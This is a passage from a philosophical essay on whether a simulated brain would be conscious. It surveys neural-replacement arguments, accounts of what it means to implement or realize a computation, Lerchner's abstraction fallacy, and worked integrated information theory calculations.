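Here *L* rises and falls with the number of active neurons and can be negative. For any given *L*, vividness settles at a value where the right-hand side is zero. At *L* = 0, a vivid experience settles at *H* = 1. As *L* falls, this value falls gradually to about 0.71 at *L* = −0.25. Below that point, the only such value is *H* = 0, so losing one more neuron ends an experience that was still fairly vivid.

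Mogensen replies that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and the equation alone does not determine whether it falls quickly. The example shows how sudden loss could make sense, but gives little reason to think it likely.

Mogensen's own solution relies on vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing in the skull is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, halfway through the operation there is no fact about whether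 Joe still has the original, vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a faint one instead. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and badly wrong about his experience, and experience doesn't vanish at any definite step.

This reply faces a problem if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. Joe would then presumably still hear the crowd but see nothing, without noticing the loss. Mogensen therefore needs a second assumption, holism, which says that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. On this assumption, the neurons that carry sound can't produce an experience of sound by themselves, so Joe can't lose his sight and keep his hearing.

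Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, but believes that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen answers that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. A defender of biology can therefore reject the fading argument without contradiction. But this isn't a reason to believe that experience needs neurons, and it doesn't help Özkural, who thinks that B still has an experience, but a different one.

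### Whether the person would notice

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational person's judgements track his experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, and Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, largely agrees. Joe's beliefs about his experience are nearly all false, which looks very much like a malfunction of introspection. Chalmers says that nothing has malfunctioned, because Joe's parts work just as the original person's did. But this follows only if malfunction depends entirely on functional organization, and Block has no reason to accept that. Mogensen agrees that there is a gap here, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone filled it, since Joe's case is clearly bizarre.

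Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. For example, patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients confabulate and aren't fully rational, whereas Joe is fully rational.

A healthy brain may also have experiences that it can't report. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that visual experience can arise from local activity at the back of the brain, which need not be available to introspection. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, uses a similar division against the dancing argument. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input as before. One reader replied that Chalmers had claimed only that the scenario was a very implausible account of the actual world, not that it was contradictory.

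Chalmers bases that judgement on familiar cases, in all of which rational, undistracted people are generally right about how things feel to them. But all of these people have living brains, in which the organization and the material have always come together, so the cases can't show whether the organization alone keeps people accurate. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that neural replacement may be just the kind of situation where self-reports fail, because the causes of the reports would produce them whether or not experience continued. Also, someone who already believes that Robot talks about bright colours without seeing any won't find Joe much stranger.

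Chalmers says his arguments make his conclusion plausible but don't prove it. Anyone who denies that Robot has experience must accept a sudden loss of experience, a borderline zone, or a person who is thoroughly mistaken about his own mind. How hard these are to accept depends on how far one trusts introspection in a brain unlike any that has ever existed.

### Whether a chip can replace a neuron exactly

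Godfrey-Smith mainly objects to an earlier step in the argument, Chalmers's claim that the functional organization stays the same. He doesn't think the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware really makes sense. What a system does can be described coarsely or finely, so functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might fall slightly out of step. Godfrey-Smith considers it an ill-posed question how exact the timing would have to be for a "perfect" duplicate. As the surgeons work, small differences accumulate in how A's brain runs and how A behaves, so he sees no reason to assume that experience is unaffected. It may change a little at first and then a lot.

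When Godfrey-Smith gave this argument in a talk, Chalmers replied that a chip's errors don't matter as long as they stay within the neuron's own noise. This point comes from his book *The Conscious Mind* and resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's. Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is part of how living systems work. Neurons also change through their normal activity, so the effects compound over time, and comparing single responses doesn't show this.

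Schwitzgebel, following Rosa Cao, lists more things a chip would have to reproduce. Nitric oxide passes straight through a neuron's membrane and acts on structures inside. The blood brings different chemicals at different times. Many changes build up inside a cell without immediately affecting its firing. He suspects only another biological neuron could match all this.

None of this refutes organizational invariance. As Mogensen notes, the principle is conditional, so it could be true even if no silicon system ever had a brain's organization. But in that case it couldn't help predict what B feels. B is functionally equivalent to A only down to a stated level of detail, and below that level the two differ. Predicting what B feels therefore requires knowing how much experience changes when function changes slightly.

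Godfrey-Smith accepts that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs only very slightly. His step from small differences in experience to large ones seems too quick. Small differences in timing might add up to different thoughts over an afternoon without making any of them less vivid. He also concedes that he hasn't shown that biological details matter, or that a computer couldn't reproduce everything important. His argument removes a guarantee that experience stays the same, but anyone who expects it to fade still needs a reason.

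### Asking the patient

Minsky thought we should take the patient's own word seriously. According to Özkural, he argued that a functionally equivalent simulation would know about consciousness and claim to be conscious, and asked why we should think it is lying. Özkural compares this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of the beetle in the box. Everyone has a box that nobody else can look into, and everyone calls what is inside a "beetle". People can use the word even if the boxes hold different things, or nothing.

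Özkural finds Minsky's argument quite convincing but sees a gap in it. Experience might mirror the brain's electrical signals but be physically distinct from them, in which case a machine could copy the signals without having the experience. B would then be mistaken rather than lying. Minsky himself also gives a reason to doubt B's reports. In the *Big Suitcase* interview, he says there are probably good evolutionary reasons why humans never acquired accurate insight into themselves. If A's reports about its own mind are unreliable, B's copies of them are no more reliable.

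A defender of Minsky could fairly ask why we believe A when B gives the same testimony. One answer is that each of us knows our own brain has experience, and A's brain is of the same kind, so in A's case we have more than testimony.

Özkural expects B to report no change even if the texture of its experience is new, because B re-creates A's memories in the new texture. The same idea suggests a reply to the dancing argument. When the switch connects the silicon circuit, the person can notice a change only by comparing the blue he sees now with the red he saw a moment ago. If the circuit that produces the colour he sees also produces the colour he remembers, he will remember seeing blue and notice no difference. So he could miss the change even if he is rational and attentive.

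A drawback of this reply is that the difference in texture doesn't affect anything B says. B describes a sunset in the same words as A and gives the same answers, however long the questioning. If A writes an essay arguing that experience has a texture, B writes the same essay, so whatever is unique to A's texture can't explain why A wrote it.

Özkural can hold that texture has effects. On a physicalist view, A's texture belongs to the brain process that moves A's hand, and B's texture belongs to the circuitry that produces B's words. Different processes can produce the same behavior, as a brass key and a steel key can open the same lock, so nobody can tell from the behavior alone which process produced it. Özkural's case for a difference in texture must therefore rest on theory, namely his premise that different physical states make for different experiences. No patient's report after the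 operation could confirm or refute it. A also couldn't report a change of texture in A's own brain if the change altered A's memories as well.

### From many devices to one computer

When the operation is over, A's skull contains tens of billions of devices, all working at once, each acting on its neighbours as the neuron it replaced did. B runs on an ordinary computer, where the states of the simulated neurons are numbers in memory. A processor fetches the numbers for one neuron, calculates its next state, stores the result and goes on to another. No part of the processor does the work of one particular neuron, and one neuron's numbers affect another's only because the processor reads the first and rewrites the second. Someone could therefore accept that silicon neurons preserve experience and still doubt that B has any.

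Chalmers adds a step to get from one to the other, in which tiny people replace the neurons. Each person follows one neuron's rules and passes on its signals. The people then double up, so that one person does the work of two and keeps a written record of the state of each. This continues until a single person does everything, moving among an enormous number of records. The setup is close to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. Chalmers concludes that the whole system would have experiences, but he doesn't expect the worker to have them, since the worker only enables one record to affect another. Replacing the worker with a processor and the paper with computer memory gives B.

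He adds the condition that the causal organization must survive the doubling up, even if only among marks on paper. Where two people used to signal to each other, one person now reads one sheet and alters another. If the organization requires only that each record still depend on the others in the old pattern, it has survived. Someone who thinks the parts must act on one another by their own powers will say that each doubling destroys a little of the organization. The fading argument has no force against this view, because it applies only to systems that share the brain's organization.

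Moravec skips the doubling up. His patient goes straight from living tissue to a program, and pressing the button tests only whether the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain. A table listing the correct output for every possible history of inputs would pass the same test with none of the internal organization of the tissue it replaced. So the patient's satisfaction with the button is no evidence that the computer has the organization Chalmers's principle requires.

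## Whether running a simulation gives the computer the brain's organization

A computer could send A's body all the right signals and still lack the organization that Chalmers's principle depends on. Some people see no reason to suppose that a simulated brain feels anything, because a simulation of a thing isn't the thing. John Searle wrote in 1980 that no one supposes "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", and Bishop and Nasuto quote the remark with approval in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026).

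Chandaria and colleagues answer Searle's hurricane example with a simulated calculator, and the same answer applies to his rainstorm remark, which counts against B only if experience is more like rain than like a sum. The calculator example shows that simulating some things produces the real thing, but it doesn't show that experience is one of them.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply to the objection in another way. They say that simulated water can make a simulated body float or dissolve simulated salt inside a virtual world, and that it doesn't matter whether the computer outside stays dry. A sceptic will answer that nothing floats in there, and that people are only interpreting numbers as floating. The same worry applies to B, because even if experience is like a sum, B has to go through the brain's steps itself, and it isn't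 enough that its programmers can interpret it as doing so.

### Whether a rock can run a program

On the simplest definition, an object implements a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam, a leading founder of computational functionalism in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that this definition is too easy to satisfy, because if people may choose the pairing freely, every ordinary object implements every computation with a finite number of states.

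Take a turnstile that goes from locked to unlocked, back to locked and then to unlocked again over four seconds. A rock lying in the sun warms up a little each second, so it is never in quite the same state twice. Call its first and third states "locked" and its second and fourth "unlocked", and the rock has gone through the turnstile's states in the right order. With enough labels, the same trick works for an afternoon of B's program. Bishop has turned this into a reductio that he calls "Dancing with Pixies": if running the right program were enough for experience, then rocks, clouds and rivers would have experiences too. (A panexperientialist may not mind a rock with some faint experience, but this would be a rock with A's entire afternoon.)

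Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing must also hold for inputs and states that did not occur. If nobody had put a coin in the turnstile, it would have stayed locked, but the rock would still have gone on to its second state, because its warming doesn't depend on coins. Chalmers's own account of functional organization requires more, because it describes a system as many parts and each part's next state depends on the others. To run B, a rock would need a separate piece for every simulated neuron, and those pieces would have to influence one another in the right pattern.

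For devices with inputs and outputs, Putnam instead concluded that functionalism would imply behaviourism, because anything that behaved as if it had a certain organization would count as having it. A defender of B therefore has to say what having the organization involves beyond producing the right behaviour.

### Simulating, implementing, realizing and duplicating

Ryota Kanai, of the Tokyo company Araya, and the philosopher Shuqin Ma distinguish four ways in which a machine may be related to a brain or to a computation:

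- **External simulation.** People interpret the machine's states as standing for the brain's. A weather model simulates a storm in this sense because forecasters read some of its numbers as pressure and others as wind speed.
- **Implementation.** The machine's states change in step with the computation's, and they would do so for every input and disturbance that the computation covers. This builds in Chalmers's condition.
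- **Intrinsic realization.** The machine implements the computation, and the states in the pairing are the machine's own. If a group of physical states counts as one computational state, belonging to that group must make a difference to how the machine behaves when something disturbs it.
- **Duplication.** The machine reproduces the brain's physical constitution as well as its organization.

System B is an external simulation of system A and clearly not a duplicate of it. Kanai and Ma hold that if experience depends on computation, intrinsic realization is what matters.

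Implementation is not enough, even when the pairing has to cover inputs that never came. A tape that only records its inputs can be paired with a program by a codebook that lists, for every possible recording, the state the program would be in after those inputs. This pairing holds whatever the inputs are, yet the tape behaves no differently when the codebook entry reads "in pain" than when it reads "asleep". Whoever wrote the codebook did all the computing. Intrinsic realization excludes the tape because the groupings of the tape's states come from the codebook.

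Kanai and Ma therefore restrict how one may group a system's physical states. Physical processes inside the system must carry it from one group to the next, and disturbing the system must change those transitions in lawful ways. Each group must be defined by what it does, and renaming the variables must leave the structure unchanged. The current group, together with the input and any intervention, must also determine the next group. McLean required this same causal closure of a brain's software.

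Their main definition then compares two systems' responses. In Özkural's letters rather than theirs, let *s* be a state of the brain A, *i* an intervention such as silencing a cell, and *u* the input that arrives meanwhile. Δᴬ gives the state that A goes into next, and Δᴮ does the same for the computer running B. A translation *h* pairs each state of A with one state of B, while *i′* and *u′* are the computer's counterparts of *i* and *u*. The computer realizes A's organization only if, for every relevant *s*, *i* and *u*,

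*h*(Δᴬ(*s*, *i*, *u*)) = Δᴮ(*h*(*s*), *i′*, *u′*)

On the left, the brain responds and we translate the result, while on the right we translate the starting point first and then let the computer respond. Both routes must arrive at the same state. Kanai and Ma also require everything measurable inside the two systems to match along the way. If A's body or surroundings are part of the organization that matters, B needs counterparts of those too.

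### Two bits, four machines

Kanai and Ma try the definition out on a system so simple that nobody need wonder whether it is conscious. It has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1, and at each step it receives an input of 0 or 1. The new *x* copies the old *y*. The new *y* is the old *x* XOR the input, which means that it is 1 if those two differ and 0 if they are the same. An outside observer sees only *x*. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the system does this:

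| Step | *x* (the output) | *y* | Input | Next *x* = *y* | Next *y* = *x* XOR input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | | | |

Now suppose that someone reaches in at step 2 and sets *y* to 1. Step 3 becomes *x* = 1, *y* = 1, and step 4 becomes *x* = 1, *y* = 0. The observer, who would have seen 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, sees 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 instead. Interventions like this one reveal what causes what inside the system. Four machines can all produce the original outputs, but they respond to the intervention quite differently:

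- **A machine with two registers.** One memory cell holds *x*, another holds *y*, and a clocked circuit keeps updating both. Setting the second cell to 1 at step 2 changes the later steps exactly as above. This machine keeps the internal causes.
- **An unrolled copy.** Here, each step has its own pair of components, one for *x* and one for *y*, wired in a line so that each pair determines the next. Every component works once. The copy gives the right output for any inputs until the line runs out, and setting its step-2 *y* to 1 has the right later effects. But no single component is *y* throughout. To hold *y* at 1 from step 2 onwards, one clamps a single cell in the register machine, whereas in the copy one has to set a new component at every step.
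- **A lookup table.** It lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs, which takes about a trillion entries for histories of forty inputs. It matches the system's behaviour perfectly and has no *y* to set. One could overwrite an entry, but that would change one answer and nothing else.
- **A recording.** It plays back 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Change the inputs, and it plays the same thing.

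The table and the recording fail the test because they do not keep the internal causes. A table whose parts updated one another like *x* and *y* would pass, but it would not really be a table. In an earlier paper, Kanai and Ma defined a state by the outputs it would produce for every possible series of inputs. By that definition, an ideal table is equivalent to the register machine. They now consider the definition incomplete because it describes a system only from outside.

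The unrolled copy is a harder case. Kanai and Ma conclude that it fails if the lasting component *y* is part of what experience depends on, and they leave open whether *y* is. The argument against the copy looks weak, because each step still causes the next in the right way, and the copy differs from the register machine only when a single intervention has to last. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that a unit of a computer's organization could be a combination of several pieces of hardware, so it isn't obvious why "whichever *y* component is current" can't count as a unit. Whether it can matters for B, because a programmer can choose whether each new value overwrites the old one or goes into fresh memory, and it would be strange if B's experience depended on that choice.

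In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a difficulty for the view that a system's experience depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. To apply it to the two-bit system, we can connect the recording to a complete register machine that stays switched off unless the inputs differ from 1, 0, 0, 1. The combined device gives the right output for any inputs, which the recording alone could not do. But on the actual run the register machine does nothing, so it is hard to see how adding it could affect whether the device feels anything.

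Kanai and Ma answer that the parts that would produce the alternative outcomes must also be at work in producing the actual one. The cell that holds *y* meets this requirement because the circuit reads and rewrites it at every step, but the switched-off machine does not meet it. This requirement seems right for the two-bit case, but it is harder to apply to a large program, which skips most of its instructions at any moment. The code for making a simulated neuron fire is idle whenever that neuron is silent, and presumably Kanai and Ma wouldn't disqualify B for that.

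### The preservation theorem

With these definitions, Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on intrinsic organization of this kind, a machine that realizes A's organization has the same experience as A. Their proof is that some rule must then assign an experience to each organization, and the same experience to organizations that match. Since A's organization and the machine's match, the rule assigns them the same experience. If the rule covers the texture of experience as well as its pattern, this is the first of the four answers to Özkural's question, and the machine experiences the same red as A.

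Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof "carries no hidden work". Its conclusion depends on the premise, and they don't argue that the premise is true. Someone who thinks experience depends on the brain's chemistry can accept the theorem and reject the premise. Özkural could accept the premise for the organization of experience and reject it for texture. The theorem does establish that "it's only a simulation" is not a sufficient reason to deny that B has experience. An opponent has to name something experience requires that B lacks.

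They also don't show that any ordinary computer meets the definition. They work out the mathematics only for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps through a finite number of states, though they add a version for near matches. A brain is continuous and noisy. B also has to meet strict requirements. In a good simulation, if an engineer changes the number that represents one neuron's voltage, the neurons connected to it will respond as they would in A. But the pairing of interventions has to work in both directions, and nothing one could do to A corresponds to halting the processor after it has updated one neuron and before it updates the next.

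Whether B passes depends on which interventions count. Kanai and Ma count only those that belong to the system's own organization, and they concede they have no full method for finding that organization in an arbitrary machine. Integrated information theory offers such a method, and its proponents apply it to the hardware.

### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner believes that no such method could help, because computation is never part of a machine's own organization. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he doesn't speak for the company. In outline, Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues as follows:

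1. A physical device goes through continuous changes. A transistor may settle near 5 volts, but nothing in its physics makes that state a "1".
2. To treat many slightly different voltages as one symbol, someone must choose a finite set of symbols and assign the voltages to them. Lerchner calls this "alphabetization" and the person who does it the "mapmaker".
3. The symbols stand for concepts, such as red. A mapmaker forms the concept by picking out what many experiences of red have in common, and so must already have experiences.
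4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

He argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can there be computation. Functionalists, he says, get the order backwards by thinking that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. The "abstraction fallacy" is the mistake of treating a description of a physical process as if it were the process. He allows that an artificial system might have experience, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

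He supports the second step with the example of a device that runs through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than another, so he infers that no computation belongs to the device itself.

The example describes a single run, so it shows only that a recording has no meaning of its own, which Kanai and Ma accept. The register machine also responds to changes in a definite way. Setting *y* to 1 at step 2 alters step 3, whether the outputs are called notes or share prices.

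Ma and Kanai (2026) develop this into the best reply to Lerchner in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They grant that labels are arbitrary, since a circuit does the same thing whether we call a voltage "1" or "0". But a claim about which voltages the circuit responds to in the same way can be wrong, because it predicts what will happen when someone changes them. If 4.8 and 5.1 volts both open the next gate, and 2 volts doesn't, the circuit groups the first two together whether or not anyone observes it. Lerchner anticipates this kind of reply and maintains that even identifying a physical state as a "hidden state" of a network involves a mapmaker. Ma and Kanai answer that he confuses naming a state with discovering what it does.

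Lerchner also argues that symbols have no causal effects. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would still switch if the symbol for pain stood for nothing. This is true, but a sodium channel in A's brain also opens because the voltage across the membrane has changed, not because anything hurts. Lerchner can say that A's pain is the physical process, so it has that process's effects. A functionalist can say the same about B, and to rule that out Lerchner needs a separate reason to think the computer's process isn't a pain.

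### The defence of Lerchner

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini, who identify a computation by what a mechanism's parts do rather than by what its symbols mean. Bishop and Nasuto argue that if two different machines perform the same computation, the computation is a type that both belong to. A type is an abstraction, and someone has to decide which machines fall under it. They conclude that tying computation to mechanisms makes the description more accurate but doesn't make it more than a description.

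The same argument would imply that storms depend on observers. Two storms over different oceans also belong to one type, and meteorologists decide where to draw the line between a storm and a strong wind, but a storm can damage a roof whether or not anyone classifies it. Bishop and Nasuto need a reason why computational types depend on observers when types of weather don't.

They find one in a logic gate, an example from Spencer and colleagues. The gate puts out 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. This physical behavior doesn't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. If 5 volts means "true", it computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are, but if 0 volts means "true", it computes OR, since its output is true when either input is.

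Ma and Kanai's distinction deals with this example too. The two readings swap the names "true" and "false" but agree about every voltage. If B's experience depended on how its circuits respond, swapping the names would not change that experience. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a note that more complex logical systems allow fewer consistent readings, but they add that a reading is always relative to a choice of threshold.

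The point about thresholds is stronger. Suppose a gate has three stable levels: low, middle and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Someone who counts only high as "1" will find an AND gate. Someone who counts both middle and high as "1" will find an OR gate, because the output is then 1 unless both inputs are low. This time the two people have grouped the states differently. Interventions confirm both descriptions, because the gate has both patterns of response.

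A machine can have an organization without a mapmaker creating it, but it may have several at once. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists must first choose a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider, though experiments can show that they chose poorly. Kanai and Ma allow that one system may have several intrinsic groupings at different grains, and call the choice among them an open question. Their theorem applies once someone has fixed the grain, and it doesn't identify which of a computer's organizations, if any, comes with an experience.

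Ma and Kanai also concede that a simulation can respond to every intervention in the right pattern and still lack further effects, such as chemical changes, that the original would have had. Searle's simulated rainstorm likewise lacks the effects of a real one. B may have the brain's organization as truly as the register machine has *x* and *y*, but anyone who thinks experience requires those further effects can still hold that B feels nothing.

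## What integrated information theory says about the computer

Kanai and Ma leave open which of a machine's several organizations, if any, comes with an experience. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers a way to calculate the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Applying the theory means working out how each physical part of a machine affects the others, regardless of what the parts represent. The circuits around a memory cell would act on it in the same way whether it held the voltage of one of B's neurons or a digit of a tax return.

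Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch applied this to brain simulation in *Consciousness* (2014). They argue that a computer simulating a conscious brain isn't thereby conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. Searle makes the same point with his rainstorm. But they add that the computer is as real as the brain, so its own causes and effects can be examined. They suspected that this would reveal many tiny integrated wholes but no large one, because each digital component is connected to so few others. They thus specify something that experience requires and B lacks, which is what Kanai and Ma ask of the simulation objection.

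### From experience to causes

IIT starts with experience and works towards the physical world. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and derive a physical requirement from each:

- An experience exists for whoever has it, so the system must have causes and effects within itself.
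- It is specific, so the system's present state must pick out a particular cause and a particular effect.
- It is a single whole. Nobody experiences the left half of a room separately from the right half. So the system must not be reducible to independent parts.
- It is definite, containing this much and no more, so a definite set of parts must underlie it.
- It has a structure (a body on a bed, a bed in a room), so groups of the system's parts must have causes and effects that overlap in a corresponding structure.

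Proponents of integrated information theory then identify an experience with the complete structure of causes and effects. The structure's shape is what the experience is like, and a number called Φ, which sums the contributions of all the structure's components, measures how much experience there is. They describe the step from the properties of experience to the requirements on a physical system as an "inference to a good explanation", so one can agree that experience is unified and still doubt that physical irreducibility explains its unity.

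### The calculation

If the two parts of Kanai and Ma's two-bit system act on each other directly and the input stays at 0, *x* copies *y* and *y* copies *x*, which makes a loop. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0 now, *x* will be 0 and *y* will be 1 at the next step.

1. **Measure the system's power over itself.** Call the present state *s* and a possible next state *s′*. The information that *s* carries about *s′* is

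   *p*(*s′* | *s*) · log₂[*p*(*s′* | *s*) / *p*(*s′*)]

   Here *p*(*s′* | *s*) is the chance that *s′* follows if someone puts the system in *s*, and *p*(*s′*) is the average chance over all the states someone might put it in. In the loop, the first is 1 and the second is 1/4, so the result is log₂ 4, or 2. The next state with the highest value is the system's effect, and a similar calculation finds its cause.
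2. **Cut the system.** Divide the parts into groups and replace the signals between them, in one direction or both, with random noise. If *p*ᶜᵘᵗ is the chance of *s′* after the cut, the loss is

   *p*(*s′* | *s*) · log₂[*p*(*s′* | *s*) / *p*ᶜᵘᵗ(*s′* | *s*)]

The loss from a cut is the smaller of its losses for the cause and the effect. To compare cuts of different sizes, each loss is divided by the number of connections that such a cut could sever. The cut with the smallest result is the weakest, and its undivided loss is the system's integrated information, φₛ. The calculation is repeated for every other set of parts. Among sets that overlap, IIT calls the one with the highest φₛ a complex and holds that only it has an experience.

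The table compares the loop with a one-way chain, in which *y* still copies *x* but *x* takes its value from outside.

| System | Signals replaced by noise | Chance of the next state | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | From *y* to *x* | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | Both directions | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chain | From *y* to *x* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two cuts to the loop tie, and the rule for ties takes the larger loss, so φₛ is 2. Neither part affects itself, so each scores zero on its own, and the pair is a complex. The chain scores zero because the cut removes no signals. Albantakis and colleagues reason that something that can't affect the rest of a system isn't really part of it. In general, φₛ is zero unless every part can affect every other, directly or through other parts. It is therefore zero for any feed-forward system, because the later parts never affect the earlier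 ones.

The unrolled copy of the two-bit system produces the same outputs as the loop, but it scores 0 for integrated information because it is feed-forward, while the loop scores 2. On this theory, two machines can therefore do the same thing while only one of them has any experience.

To illustrate the exclusion rule in step 4, Albantakis and colleagues use three units that influence one another unreliably. One unit alone has a φₛ of 0.06, that unit and a second together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the highest value, so it is the complex, and the trio has no experience even though its φₛ is above zero.

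The theory's formulas are still changing. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) says some indeterminism is essential, because a system must specify a range of alternative states for itself. If so, the value of 2 given above for the perfectly predictable loop may be wrong, and engineers who make digital circuits as predictable as possible are removing something that experience needs.

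### Experience in small systems but not in heaps

By the 2022 formulas, two parts that copy each other have a minute amount of experience. In this respect IIT resembles panpsychism, and it does not limit experience to brains or living things. But a heap of sand has no experience, because the grains hardly affect one another. A crowd has none either, because each person's brain is far more integrated than the crowd is. The exclusion rule also applies within a complex, so a group of neurons has no separate experience while it is part of one.

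Many panpsychists also believe that matter has an inner nature beyond what it does, and that this inner nature is experience. Albantakis and colleagues hope to describe everything physical as cause-effect power, "all the way down", without inner natures. So although Özkural and IIT's supporters both find experience in very simple things, they disagree about B. Özkural expects the computer to have experience because it is a physical system, while under IIT the answer depends on which of its parts form a whole.

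### The 117-unit computer

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, turned Tononi and Koch's suspicion into a worked example. They designed a simple stored-program computer of 117 units to simulate a target system of four on-off units, called P, Q, R and S. Four data registers hold the target's simulated states, while other registers hold its rules as a program. A selecting circuit combines the two to find the next state. A buffer holds this state until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer needs eight updates to reproduce one step of the target, but its data registers go through exactly the same sequence of states.

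The four units of the target form a single complex, with a Φ that Marshall and colleagues describe as high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. If the theory is right, the computer contains 24 tiny, separate experiences, none of which is the target's. For a B on such a machine, this amounts to the fourth answer to Özkural's question, that B has no experience, though parts of the hardware have a little.

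Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target with a different four-unit system, which follows a pattern-making rule known as Rule 110. The new target had a very different cause-effect structure. The computer simulated it just as faithfully, but the computer's own cause-effect structure remained simple and much the same as before. That structure depends on how the computer is built and hardly at all on what it simulates.

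In IIT, the units of a complex may each contain many components and take several updates to change state. The right grain is whichever gives the highest φₛ, so the computer has to be checked at coarser grains too. Marshall and colleagues report that it still fails at those grains, for two reasons. The groups of components that qualify as units don't correspond to P, Q, R and S, and too much of the traffic has to pass through a few central parts, which is the kind of bottleneck that the search for the weakest cut finds.

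The case for extending this result to a whole brain rests on the computer's design. A larger computer of the same type could simulate any system, and Marshall and colleagues argue that the features that break up the small one would remain at any size. Findlay and colleagues conclude, a little more cautiously, that a computer could reproduce our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". Nobody has calculated φₛ for a real processor, let alone for the thousands of graphics processors that ran Digital Brain. These processors work in parallel and exchange signals constantly, so they differ from the 117-unit computer in more than size. Still, each has far more connections inside it than to its neighbours, which suggests that it would be easy to find a good place to cut the system.

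### Hardware wired like a brain

Under IIT, being made of silicon does not prevent a system from being conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The chips that Chalmers's surgeons leave in A's skull might be such a brain, since they act on one another directly, whereas B's simulated neurons act on one another only through the processor. Someone who accepts IIT can therefore agree with Chalmers about the silicon brain and disagree with him about B.

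Albantakis and colleagues, however, require each unit of a complex to be internally integrated too, since otherwise one could "make something out of nothing". If each of Chalmers's chips calculates its responses with a tiny processor like the one in the 117-unit computer, it may not qualify as a unit, and the brain would divide into complexes that are each only part of a chip. To avoid this, the surgeons would need internally integrated chips.

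Chalmers would also ask what happens to A's experience as the number of suitable units falls. IIT permits the sudden change that he finds implausible. In the three-unit example, gradually strengthening the third unit's connections could raise the trio's φₛ from 0.13 to just over 0.17. The pair would then stop being a complex and its experience would end, although its own parts had hardly changed. Anyone who shares Chalmers's distrust of such jumps has a reason to doubt the exclusion rule.

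Neuromorphic computers, which imitate the parallel, distributed wiring of nervous systems, are the obvious machines to examine next. Marshall and colleagues plan to make one simulate a small target and then compare the two structures. They foresee that the computer might have a negligible structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that matches it. In the second case, the computer would have an experience different from the target's, which is close to the third answer to Özkural's question. The calculation will be harder than for an ordinary computer, whose bottlenecks lower its score but also allow shortcuts in computing it.

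### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned pairs like the loop and its unrolled copy into a general objection to IIT. They argued that any network with loops has a feed-forward equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers learn about people's experiences from what they say or do, such as which button they press. The two networks would behave identically, so no experiment of this kind could tell them apart. Yet according to IIT, only the network with loops has experience. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT, and any other theory that ties experience to causal structure in this way, is either false or untestable. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of IIT's anti-functionalism, draws the same contrast and notes that the feed-forward equivalent needs more parts and has zero Φ.

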